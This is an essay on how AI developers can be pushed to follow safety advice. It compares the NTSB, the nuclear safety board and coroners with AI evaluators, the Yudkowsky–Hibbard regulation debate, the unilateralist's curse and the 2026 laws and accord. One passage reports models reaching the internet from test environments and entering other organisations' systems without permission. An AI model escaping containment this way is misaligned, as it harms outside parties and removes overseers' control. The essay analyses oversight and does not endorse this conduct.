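On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The board's chairwoman, Homendy (2026), told senators in *Oral Testimony before the Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation* that ADS-B In would have alerted the helicopter's pilots, who got no alert, 48 seconds before the collision. It would have given the jet's pilots 59 seconds of warning instead of 19.5. She rejected the argument that the equipment was too expensive,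 saying that a small plane needs only a tablet, a headset and a receiver costing a few hundred dollars, and that American Airlines had already fitted it to more than 300 jets.

Homendy was defending her own agency's advice, and an investigator can ask for the safest option without paying for it. The collision also had other causes. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) blamed airspace design, oversight and risk management at both the FAA and the Army. Any agency that has made 15,800 recommendations can find a rejected one that is relevant to a later disaster. But the board had warned about this kind of accident for decades. After an airliner hit a small plane in Indiana in 1969, killing 83 people, it asked for collision-avoidance systems in all civil aircraft. According to Homendy, it took another two decades and an order from Congress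 before the FAA required such a system.

Congress is now involved again. Homendy supported a Senate bill, the ROTOR Act. The NTSB objected that a House bill, the ALERT Act, would require most civil aircraft to carry receiving equipment only in the airspace around busier airports. Air Data News reported in *Deadly Washington midair collision sparks dispute between FAA and NTSB* that the FAA and the board were still in dispute in June 2026. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reports that by 18 November negotiators from both houses had agreed on requirements for ADS-B In, but not on the provisions for military aircraft. The recommendation may become law about 18 years after the board first made it. The board never gained the power to require it, but its public record gave legislators a proposal and earlier warnings to cite.

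### The nuclear board

The US Department of Energy runs the sites that make and maintain the country's nuclear weapons, and it also regulates their safety. The energy secretary therefore judges the safety of an operation the secretary also runs, as the chief executive of an AI company does. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) to advise the secretary, whom the DNFSB's *Enabling Legislation* (2016) calls both "operator and regulator". The board may investigate a practice that could harm the public before an accident happens. Since 2019 the law has entitled it to "prompt and unfettered access" to sites, staff and information.

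The U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) makes it difficult for the secretary to ignore the board's advice:

1. The board sends the secretary a draft with its supporting data, and the secretary has 30 days to comment.
2. The board sends a final recommendation, publishes it and invites comments from the public.
3. Within 45 days of publication, or up to 90 if the board agrees, the secretary must accept or reject the recommendation, in whole or in part, and publish the answer.
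4. If the secretary rejects any of it, the board must either reaffirm the recommendation or revise it.
5. The secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, publish the reasons and report them to committees in Congress.
6. For anything the secretary accepts, the department has to produce a plan, normally within 90 days, and complete it within a year or explain the delay to Congress.

The secretary can still reject a recommendation, but has to do so twice, the second time after the board's response to the first rejection is on the public record. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat, the president decides. The published documents leave out classified information, so the secretary has to answer even when some details are secret.

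The draft lets the department correct mistakes before they become public, but the department could also use its month with the draft to talk the board into asking for less. A recommendation that the board softened at that stage would later count as accepted.

### Coroners in England and Wales

Coroners have a weaker version of the same arrangement. If a coroner investigating a death finds circumstances that could cause more deaths, the coroner must report them to a person or organisation that may be able to act. The recipient has 56 days to reply in writing, according to the Chief Coroner's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*. The Chief Coroner normally publishes the report and the reply.

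The Preventable Deaths Tracker, a project at King's College London, found that 1,495 reports (28%) had received no response and another 741 (14%) only a partial one. Patient Safety Learning, which relayed the figures, added that nobody officially monitors whether a response leads to any action. So at most 58% of the reports had a full set of replies, and some of those replies may not have promised any action.

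On 1 January 2025 the Chief Coroner, Alexia Durran, began naming the organisations that had failed to reply, and she now publishes a list every six months. The law firm Ashfords, in *Dodging the 'badge of dishonour'* (2025), counted 37 organisations on the first list, 17 of them in healthcare. According to *Prevention of Future Death reports* (2026), by the law firm Clyde & Co, 16 reports from 2024 still lacked at least one reply when Durran published her latest annual report. The naming may have prompted some late replies, but these figures don't prove it, because the first is a count of organisations and the second is a count of reports.

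A coroner can extend the deadline but has no legal power to do anything else. Durran thinks this is right, because "coroners are judges, not regulators". But an organisation that breaks its legal duty to reply risks only appearing on a list.

### What helps a recommendation succeed

Nobody has run an experiment in which the same board makes the same recommendations with and without a duty on recipients to reply. But these cases suggest four things that help get recommendations followed, and the NTSB has all of them.

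Recommendations get more attention soon after an accident. In March 2025, less than two months after the Washington collision, the NTSB made urgent recommendations about the airspace around the airport, and by its account the transport secretary acted immediately. The comparison with ADS-B In isn't quite fair, because changing the airspace around one airport is much easier than re-equipping a national fleet. But OpenAI similarly made its new monitoring system compulsory only after the Hugging Face incident.

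Access to evidence makes a recommendation harder to dispute, and publishing the replies makes it embarrassing to give a poor excuse for rejecting one. Finally, a regulator can turn advice into a rule for a whole industry. If the FAA accepts a recommendation, every airline may have to follow it, which also removes the worry that a careful company will be at a disadvantage to a careless one.

AI advisers have some of these advantages, mostly because developers allow them:

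| Adviser | Investigation of accidents | Access to evidence | Replies to recommendations | Who can act on a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Required by law | Guaranteed by law | Required from the transport secretary, and public | Congress |
| Nuclear board | Allowed by law, with or without an accident | Guaranteed by law | Required, public, and repeated after a refusal | Congress, or the president in an emergency |
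| Coroners | Required by law after certain deaths | Guaranteed by law | Required, usually public, often missing | Nobody in particular |
| METR | At a developer's invitation | By agreement, with redactions | Up to the developer | Nobody in particular |
| UK and US government AI institutes | At a developer's invitation | By agreement | Up to the developer | Legislators, if they choose |
| Uninvited outsider | None | Public information | Up to the developer | Nobody in particular |

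California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own safety framework, and the European Union uses similar documents to judge compliance with its AI Act. But these laws don't require a developer to answer METR.

### What AI companies did with their promises

No public body keeps an NTSB-style list for AI. The nearest substitute is a study of promises companies had already made. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how many of these commitments the 16 companies had visibly kept.

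They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. Two researchers scored every company on every question, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%.

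Companies scored best, at 92%, on marking or tracing AI-generated sound and images. The score was this high partly because companies with no such products passed automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%, still higher than for any other commitment. Every company published what its models could do, which is unsurprising because companies want to sell their models.

The companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure must be right, since eleven companies scored zero, three scored two thirds and the remaining two can only have scored one third. The companies averaged 34% on encouraging outsiders to report flaws, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had shared private safety information with the government.

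A zero means the researchers found no published evidence. A company might protect its weights well and sensibly say little about how, so the 17% probably understates actual security. Other scores may be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although its encrypted messaging prevents the detection of some abuse. The commitments were often so vague that the researchers had to decide what would count as keeping them.

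All 16 companies had accepted all eight commitments, so the most flattering measure, acceptance, was 100%. The 53% is an estimate, based on public evidence, of how much they then did. They might have done some of that without the White House. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report within about six months on what they did for each commitment and what they changed because of it. They also recommend making commitments more precise. The 2023 document was three pages long, and the White House accord of September 2026 is only one.

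### What the safety frameworks promise

A company can also score well on keeping its promises by promising very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) assessed what twelve developers' frameworks committed them to, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

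They also worked out a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion:

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The four ceilings average almost exactly 54%, so the headings seem to carry equal weight. The gap is widest for governance, and closing it would mostly mean copying a rival's organisation chart. Anthropic scored 75% for having a senior executive in charge of risk, while the median was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. By contrast, every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would accept, so there was no good example to copy.

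These scores measure what companies have written down, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. They don't mean that companies broke 82% of their promises, because most had never promised to meet the standards of a nuclear plant. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The scores also predate Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause.

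The vague wording is a more serious problem. Most of the frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development. A company that has promised to consider a pause can keep its promise by considering one briefly. California's fines are unlikely to change that, because such a promise is very hard to break.

### Why a high acceptance rate can be a bad sign

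Suppose one adviser makes ten easy recommendations and the developer adopts nine. A second adviser makes the same ten, with the same result, but also makes ten difficult ones, and the developer adopts three of those. The second adviser has a lower acceptance rate, 60% compared with 90%, but the developer has adopted three more safeguards. An adviser judged by acceptance rate would learn to leave out the difficult recommendations.

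The developer can have the same effect by limiting what advisers may suggest, as OpenAI did with its 14-day limit in the gpt-oss review. The 50% of recommendations OpenAI acted on there is not comparable to the NTSB's 80%, because the NTSB can recommend changes that take a decade.

A simple rate also gives every recommendation equal weight. After a plane crashed near Buffalo in 2009, killing 50 people, the NTSB made 25 recommendations to the FAA and eventually closed ten because it found the FAA's response unacceptable. Whether the FAA did well depends on how important those ten were. Roggow found that recommendations about training, and about management or regulation, seemed to fail relatively often. This is worrying for AI because so many proposed safeguards concern how a company makes decisions.

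The rate can also understate an adviser's usefulness. Recipients sometimes act while the NTSB is still investigating, before it has made a recommendation for them to accept. After a light rail vehicle overran the end of its track in Pennsylvania in May 2025, the operator worked with investigators and cut the approach speed at end-of-track stations from 15 miles per hour to 5. The board recorded 356 of these early actions that year, nearly three times the number of new recommendations it issued.

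### What a duty to respond adds

A duty to respond to advice leaves the decision with the developer. Hobbes thought that a promise to follow advice turned it into a command, but a promise to answer it doesn't. The developer does have to do some work to respond, and can no longer refuse by saying nothing.

If a company must respond publicly to a recommendation, somebody there has to read it and find a reason for refusing that will hold up in public, and may discover that there isn't a good one. The adviser learns from the response whether to drop the idea, improve it or find better evidence. If the company accepts, a timetable lets everyone see later whether it followed through. If it refuses and this turns out badly, investigators can look up what the company knew and why it went ahead.

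The coroners' experience suggests that a duty to reply needs somebody to chase missing replies, and the FAA's experience suggests that a recipient can reply for years without changing its mind. The duty also can't extend to everyone, because if any member of the public could demand a reasoned reply, people using AI to write proposals would soon send the safety team more than it could answer. Limiting the duty to proposals from a few recognised reviewers would be more practical. The team could reply briefly to minor suggestions and keep its reasons confidential where publishing them would help an attacker.

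A developer could put the transport secretary's three possible answers and the 90-day deadline into its next contract with a reviewer without waiting for a law. Under such terms, OpenAI would have had to give the public a reason for every gpt-oss recommendation it didn't act on.

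## Whether a refused safeguard may be imposed

A developer with a duty to respond can still refuse a safeguard indefinitely, as long as it keeps giving reasons. Someone who thinks the safeguard would prevent a catastrophe will then want to know whether anyone may impose it. Two people set out most of the argument over that question by email in May 2003, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

### Guidelines or laws

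In 2001 Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute offered AI projects guidelines for building a safe AGI, which any of them could ignore. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the much longer document behind the guidelines, Yudkowsky (2001) thought that having governments enforce such rules would do more harm than good.

He expected the most advanced projects to attract the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to solve the safety problem. A committee, he thought, would enforce whatever its members found plausible. Every compulsory feature he had heard proposed was supposed to be "unbreakable" or "nonremovable", like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He thought such restraints would be useless because a mind able to rewrite itself would stay safe only if it wanted to. In his view, a review board of distinguished scientists would help only if there were so many leading projects that at least one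 was less competent than the board, but the board would then impose its ideas on all the better projects too.

Yudkowsky also compared a safety law with a law requiring programmers to write well-organised code. Such a law can make someone who doesn't understand good organisation write code that looks organised but probably isn't. He did not believe anyone could write a law that a court could check and that would guarantee a safe AI. He thought informal pressure was much better, because the people applying it could judge how well a project was doing.

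Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought this put too much trust in individuals. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he predicted that the dangerous AIs would run on computers costing $5 billion, not on the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. The owners of those computers would therefore set the AIs' goals, with companies choosing profit and governments choosing political and military power. He argued that only a strong public movement, acting through elected governments, could force such owners to protect everyone else, as regulation already did with makers of cars and household chemicals. He wanted an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules.

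In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Yudkowsky (2003) replied that few people want to destroy the world, so the real danger was that somebody would do it by accident. He had not written his guidelines to make programmers do anything against their will. He would be astonished if he could get even fully cooperative people to understand his method, and he saw no chance of enforcing it on someone who opposed it. He added that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject well enough to have written the guidelines themselves.

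If that last claim is true, regulation and voluntary advice both fail, because a team that needs the advice can't use it. An outsider could at most teach the team.

The two men were also imagining different technologies. Yudkowsky feared a single AI that would suddenly improve itself far beyond human ability. He thought Hibbard was assuming that AI would improve gradually, at about the same rate for everyone, and that a government worker could look at a design and tell whether it was safe. Yudkowsky conceded that he might dismiss the matter as "ordinary politics" if AI turned out like that. In a reply on 11 May, Hibbard (2003) denied assuming most of this. He agreed that regulating AI would not be simple, but pointed out that government workers already regulated the design of nuclear power stations.

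### One enforceable rule

Later that month Yudkowsky issued a challenge that he said no advocate of AI regulation had met: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". The regulation also had to improve the chances of a safe outcome if a government tried to enforce it. Hibbard (2003) replied on 29 May with a draft, warning that he had no practical experience of regulation and that professionals would need to refine it.

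His rule covered any machine that learned, meaning that its responses changed over time, and that could exceed a certain limit on operations per second. He guessed that the limit should be about 10<sup>15</sup>. Such a machine's only initial reinforcement value, meaning what it is rewarded for, had to be "human happiness". Experts in human behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and that program would supply the reward. Harmless systems above the limit could apply for an exemption.

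Hibbard offered two ways to enforce the rule. Under the strict one, only a government project could build such machines, perhaps with several competing designs, as in the Manhattan Project. The most powerful chips would go only to inspected computing centres, and chips would stop working in large clusters that had no inspection certificate. Police would recruit informers, since people on big projects take bribes and quarrel. The milder version would also license projects outside government. Inspectors would join their design teams, and the designers would have to convince them that the project was complying.

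The enforcement plan has held up better than the rule, which would have been a serious mistake. Evaluators now work inside AI companies, though by invitation, and anyone training a leading model still needs a huge number of chips from a few factories. The rule's limit would have caught a great many small businesses, because a single data-centre chip can now do about 10<sup>15</sup> simple operations a second. The rule would also have forbidden learning to predict text, which is how today's leading models begin their training. Worst of all, a machine rewarded for happy faces has an incentive to produce them by any means available, whether or not the people are happy.

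So Hibbard met half of the challenge. His rule was specific and probably enforceable, but it's hard to believe it would have made anyone safer.

### What has happened since

Hibbard was right about ownership. A few very rich companies build the most powerful models, and their executives make the important decisions. Yudkowsky was right that these companies would attract excellent researchers, but this has protected the public less than he hoped because the researchers don't make those decisions. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. At OpenAI, executives reportedly dismissed warnings from staff.

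Yudkowsky's prediction about legislators looks wrong so far, since none of the main AI laws demands an AI with an unbreakable conscience. They mostly set out what a company must write down, test and report, and a court can check whether it has done so. He is still right that no law guarantees a safe AI, but that is an unreasonable standard for a law, since even seat-belt laws don't guarantee that anyone will survive a crash.

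Whether Yudkowsky is right that guidelines can't save a team unable to write them depends on the safeguard. A company can require two people to approve any copy of a model's weights even if it could not have thought of the rule itself. OpenAI improved its biology tests because METR told it what was missing. But Yudkowsky was writing about how to give the right goals to a mind far more intelligent than its makers, and nobody has yet tested his claim on such a mind.

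AI has so far progressed mostly at the pace Hibbard expected. In a message of 26 May, Hibbard (2003) predicted that real machine intelligence was decades away and would take further years or decades to start improving explosively, so the public would have time to react. AI has arrived gradually, from several companies with similar abilities, which is roughly the situation Yudkowsky called ordinary politics. That may not last, because METR estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before.

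Hibbard was too confident about the politics. He thought unregulated AI would be politically impossible once people saw what it could do, and that without regulation the chance of an unsafe AI was close to 1. Some governments have passed laws, but the US government responded to the incidents of 2026 with a voluntary accord. His probability estimate is untested, and he gave no calculation for it.

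Yudkowsky has since moved further towards compulsion than Hibbard did. In *Time* magazine in March 2023, he called for governments to stop large AI training runs worldwide and track chip sales. In 2001 he had thought such a ban nearly impossible. He still doubted that developers could make AI safe, but no longer thought that leaving safety to them was the better choice.

### The unilateralist's curse

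If the government does nothing, an outsider who becomes convinced that a training run is dangerous could sabotage it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives her a reason to hesitate even if she is neither selfish nor foolish.

Suppose that imposing a certain safeguard would do more harm than good, perhaps because it would wreck a careful project and put a careless one in the lead. Let the true value of imposing it be −1. Several outsiders could impose it, and each estimates this value separately. Their estimates are right on average but have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Any outsider whose estimate is above 0 imposes the safeguard.

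A single outsider acts wrongly if her error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. With *N* independent outsiders, the probability that at least one of them acts is

1 − *F*(1)<sup>*N*</sup>

where *F*(1), about 0.84, is the probability that an error is below 1. For ten outsiders this gives 1 − 0.84<sup>10</sup>, or about 82%.

| Outsiders able to impose the safeguard | Chance that at least one wrongly does so |
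|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

The most mistaken outsider decides for everyone, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. This makes a larger group riskier, even though its members are no worse at judging. The same arithmetic applies to blocking something good. If a training run is really worth +1 and any of ten people can sabotage it, one of them probably will.

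The 82% figure assumes that the outsiders' mistakes are independent, but people who read the same alarming essays make correlated mistakes. If half the variance in each person's error comes from a source they all share, the chance that at least one of the ten outsiders acts falls to about 54%, which is still more than three times the risk from one person.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The outsiders could share their evidence, though they may still disagree afterwards. They could also require a higher estimate before acting. If all ten waited for an estimate above 1 instead of above 0, the chance that any of them would impose the harmful safeguard would fall from 82% to 21%. Or they could accept a group decision even when they privately think it wrong. If the ten voted and acted only on a majority, they would impose the harmful safeguard about 0.2% of the time, assuming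 their errors were independent.

On the second remedy, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, rightly notes that people who know about the curse can allow for it, so not every group is subject to it. But to allow for it, an outsider has to guess how many others considered the same act and decided against it. She usually won't know, because people seldom announce a decision not to sabotage something.

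A more troubling objection is that people who defied those around them have sometimes done great good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists several, including Harriet Tubman, who led slaves to freedom, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be false. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret papers about the Vietnam War, and admit that conformity might have had a bad record overall. They reply that people may remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures. They add that if people are generally too timid, a tendency to act alone could have done good on balance and still be worth correcting in some cases.

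Ellsberg gave the public information and left it to decide about the war. An employee who reveals that a company ignored its own safety tests does the same. Sabotage takes the decision away from everyone else, so Ellsberg's example does little to justify it. "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally," as one commenter on the post put it, is a sensible compromise.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thought existing institutions usually deal with the curse. A researcher who finds a promising but risky drug should generally pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. He thought the curse mattered most for new technologies, weakly regulated fields and small chances of enormous harm, and that future AI belonged in all three groups. In such a field, neither an outsider nor a developer can assume that somebody else will correct their mistakes.

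### Developers who decide alone

Now suppose that six companies can each release a kind of AI system whose true value to the world is −1. A release by any one of them puts the system into the world, however cautious the others are. If each company decides separately and makes the same sort of error as the outsiders did, there is a 65% chance that at least one releases it.

Those companies were acting purely for the common good, but real ones also expect to make money. If each adds 0.5 for its own profit, it will release the system whenever it estimates the value to the world above −0.5, and the chance that at least one does so rises to 89%. A developer that complains of outsiders acting on their private judgement therefore has to explain why its own should decide for everyone. The usual answer is that it owns the model, which gives it a legal right that a saboteur lacks but doesn't make its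 estimate of the danger more accurate.

A vote among the six companies would help, but Bostrom and colleagues describe two faults in votes of this kind. They may exclude millions of people who would be affected and mostly object, and they may exclude people who could have joined the group but didn't because they thought the project was a bad idea. Some talented researchers have presumably declined to build AGI because they consider it too dangerous, so they would have no vote if only the companies building it did.

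Nobody has asked the general public whether it accepts the risk. Customers agree to use a company's products, but their neighbours and people in other countries don't. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians described by Bommasani and colleagues, 48% said they were worried or pessimistic about generative AI, and 38% said they were optimistic or excited. This shows that the public is divided, but not that it has consented or demanded that anyone stop.

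Requiring every individual's consent would be impossible, since any one of eight billion people could then forbid anything. Hibbard's answer was the consent of the governed. He wrote that people naturally resist changes that others force on them, and that anyone who respected humanity enough to want a safe AI for it should also respect it enough to involve it. Elections are a crude way to involve people, but a legislature can at least hear from the companies and their critics, bind all the companies equally and repeal its mistakes. A person who acts alone does none of this. By the tests for an imposition, a law and an act of sabotage both take the decision from the developer, but a law needs many people's approval, so it is less likely to result from one person's unusually large error.

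### What the laws require

California and the European Union now require the largest AI developers to take some precautions, and New York will do so from January 2027. All three leave much to the developer's discretion.

| Measure | What a large developer must do | What it may choose | What outsiders proposed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | How much risk to accept, and whether to hire outside assessors | Frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
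| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Publish and follow a similar framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Much the same | Frameworks |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Assess and reduce serious risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Whether to sign the code or show compliance another way | Much of the code, which independent experts drafted |
| White House accord | Nothing | All of it | Outside audits |

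SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which would take a computer at Hibbard's limit of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second about 3,200 years. The heaviest duties fall on developers earning over $500 million a year. They normally have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also say how far they used outside evaluators, but may answer that they used none.

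SB 53 requires a company to keep a framework but leaves most of its contents to the company. This avoids the problem Yudkowsky worried about, that a committee would choose the wrong safety theory, but it lets a company choose a weak one. A developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause nearly two months after SB 53 took effect, and the law did not forbid it.

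METR had proposed such frameworks in 2023. In June 2025, before SB 53 passed, Bommasani and colleagues recommended reports of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluation and a legal safe harbour for the evaluators. They called their approach "trust but verify" and took no position on any particular bill. Legislators adopted the first two but required neither outside evaluation nor a safe harbour.

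New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The version they passed in June would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have come much closer to imposing a refused safeguard, because a court could have overruled a company's judgement about a release. The amendments brought the law close to California's, which has no such ban. New York will have its own office to oversee developers, and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

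In Europe the AI Act is binding and the code of practice is voluntary, but a company that declines to sign the code must still convince the European Commission that it is obeying the Act. Signing is probably the easiest way to satisfy the Commission, which can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code goes further on outside review than the American laws do. It calls for independent evaluators to test signatories' riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified.

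### The White House accord

The accord of September 2026 has no legal force. Mascellino describes four layers: controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board that hears from all of them. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law.

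The original document set no dates, but on 3 December officials met the six signatories and agreed on some. The White House now lists SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, in place of xAI, which had signed. According to the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it plans to introduce its controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the company "will aim" to have its independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

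Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract on December 31. Under the reported terms, the company also chooses its own auditor and doesn't have to publish the findings. The dates are still useful because anyone can see in January whether a company has hired an auditor, while the vaguer promise in September couldn't be checked that way.

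This agreement carries little of the hidden threat of regulation that a voluntary agreement with a government can contain. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reports that the task force that negotiated the dates has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and is supposed to guard against too much regulation. A company that misses a deadline can expect some embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure.

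### Whether to make audits compulsory

American legislators have found outside auditing the hardest proposal to enact. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required annual audits. Bommasani and colleagues noted that bills under discussion in Illinois and New York in 2025 had similar provisions, but New York's final law does not. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. So neither state's law requires the outside auditing that the companies have promised the White House.

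Brundage and colleagues show why simply ordering a company to hire an auditor might achieve little. They describe four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company says. At the second level, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential information and examine the whole organisation. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out the top two levels, so companies could not comply with a law that required them now. If the law required only "an audit", it might get the lowest level.

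Brundage and colleagues therefore concentrate on making audits good and giving companies reasons to want them. Governments could require audits of the AI systems they buy and require the sellers to carry insurance against AI risks. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies. It would set standards with the government's approval and could bar bad auditors. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

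The pressure here comes mostly from customers, so a company is free to refuse and lose the sale. It would work well on a company that sells to governments and hospitals, but would do less about a system that a company uses only inside its own laboratories, where no customer can set conditions. That gap is a good reason to require at least a basic audit by law once there are enough competent auditors.

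### The case for compulsion

The reason companies give for refusing safeguards is one of the best arguments for imposing them. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, arguing that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would set the pace of development. If that is its real reason, a law that binds every company removes the objection.

In an invented example, six companies would each give up $5 billion in sales for the safety that an extra month of testing would bring. The month costs a company $2 billion if all six delay, but $10 billion if it delays alone, because its rivals take its customers. Each company will refuse if an outsider suggests the delay to it separately, but each should support a law requiring all six to delay. The companies might also coordinate voluntarily, but any of them could leave, and some kinds of coordination between competitors may break competition law.

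Compulsion is also the normal response when one party profits from a risk and others bear it. A chemical company isn't allowed to keep a leaking tank, even if its engineers are smarter than the inspector. The threat of lawsuits deters a company less when the damage could exceed everything it owns, and money can't repair a very large disaster. The German court's principle from the collider case, that graver harms justify action at lower probabilities, also supports compulsion. Advocates of compulsion can add that companies visibly did only about half of what they promised the White House in 2023.

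This shows that refusing a safeguard can be reasonable for each company but bad for everyone, including the companies, and advice alone will not fix that. It does not show that any particular safeguard works.

### The case against compulsion

Hibbard's draft is some of the best evidence for the other side. He was intelligent and public-spirited, and he had thought about the subject for years. If Congress had enacted his rule in 2003, the law would have required a dangerous design and forbidden most of the methods developers now use. Committees might have improved the wording, but they could not have foreseen how AI would develop any better than he did. Unlike a bad suggestion, which a developer can ignore without loss, a bad law applies to everyone until legislators repeal it.

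Rules can also push the work towards people who ignore them. Yudkowsky warned in 2001 that if governments outlawed AI research, the leading project would more likely belong to a rogue state or a fringe group. Hibbard replied that outlaws would be hindered by the need to hide their computers and experts, while a government could spend enormous sums on a safe project. Today's data centres are large enough to be hard to hide, which supports his point about outlaws. He had less to say about countries with no rules, which he called "a disturbing problem". He hoped that the world would be more cooperative by the time it mattered, but that doesn't seem to have happened.

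Lawmakers can suffer from the unilateralist's curse too. If a release would do good, worth +1, and any one of ten governments can block it everywhere, the chance that at least one wrongly does so is again 82%. Most governments can only keep a product out of their own market, so the real figure would be lower. But a developer that finds it impractical to build a separate model for each place will tend to follow the strictest rules. This is a stronger reason for having one regulator, or governments that accept each other's tests, than for having no regulation.

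Imposing safeguards can also make companies less candid. METR learned much of what it knows about Anthropic because the company volunteered documents and let its staff talk. A company that expects a regulator to use every admission against it will have lawyers in those conversations. A government that can halt or license AGI projects can also favour its friends. Yudkowsky raised the general worry in 2001, writing that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" tends to work badly as a social process, because somebody else soon says the same thing.

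These objections count most against laws that tell developers how to design an AI, and much less against a duty to admit an auditor, report an accident or answer a recommendation. A duty of that kind that proved pointless would waste some staff time and perhaps a few weeks. A power to stop a release is more dangerous to get wrong in either direction, so legislators who want one should make it narrow. For example, an agency might be able to delay a release for sixty days if independent testers found a specified danger. The developer could appeal to a court, and the power might lapse after three years unless the legislature renewed it.

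Making reviewers' recommendations binding would go too far. When a reviewer of gpt-oss objected to the ProtocolQA test, for instance, OpenAI kept it, and may well have been right to. If the law had made the recommendation binding, OpenAI would have had to drop the test.
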